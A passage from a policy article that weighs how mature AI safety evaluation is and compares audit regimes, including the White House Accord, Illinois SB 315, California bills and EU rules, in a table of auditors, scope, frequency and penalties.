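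The complaint that evaluation is immature is stronger, and evaluators make it themselves. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is very hard to make results informative beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, a Stanford evaluation researcher, said results vary more as testing moves from a model to a system to several agents, and called it "a mess". A law that required models to pass today's tests could give a dangerous model official approval.

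But much of what Illinois requires of an auditor doesn't depend on that science. An ordinary auditor can settle from records whether a developer ran the assessment it promised in its framework, published the report on time and gave someone senior the authority to stop a release. The objection that the science is immature applies mainly to the code of practice, under which outsiders have to judge what a model might do, and the code partly allows for this.

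Those who want legal duties also have the stronger argument about the Accord. Henry Papadatos, who runs the research group SaferAI, told Curi that public transparency based on companies' goodwill isn't sufficient. The National Law Review adds that, without published reports, the public may have to take the companies' word that they passed, in which case an outside audit would tell the public no more than a self-attestation. The Accord's supporters can reply that a short pledge signed in September 2026 takes effect sooner than an Illinois audit in 2028, and that the companies could fill its gaps by publishing their auditors' terms and findings.

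The table compares the schemes as they stood in December 2026.

| Scheme | Who checks | What they check | How often | Who sees the result | What failure costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | An outside auditor the company picks | Whether the company's controls work as it intends | Not set | The board committee | No legal penalty |
| Illinois SB 315 | An outside auditor the developer picks | Compliance with the Act's main safety section, including the developer's own framework | Yearly from 2028 | The public and the state, with redactions | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
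| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Designated organisations and registered auditors, if a developer hires one | Risks of AI systems and models | Not set | The state gets a yearly report from each designated organisation | Nothing for a developer that hires nobody |
| EU, most high-risk uses | The provider | Its quality system and technical documentation | Before sale and after a substantial modification, from December 2027 | Authorities on request | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
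| EU, some biometric systems | A notified body | The same, with its own tests if needed | As above, plus periodic audits | The provider and the authorities | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, and loss of the certificate |
| EU code of practice | Independent evaluators, with two exceptions | Four severe risks of the most capable models | For each new model | The EU's AI Office, and the public in summary where needed | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaching the Act itself |
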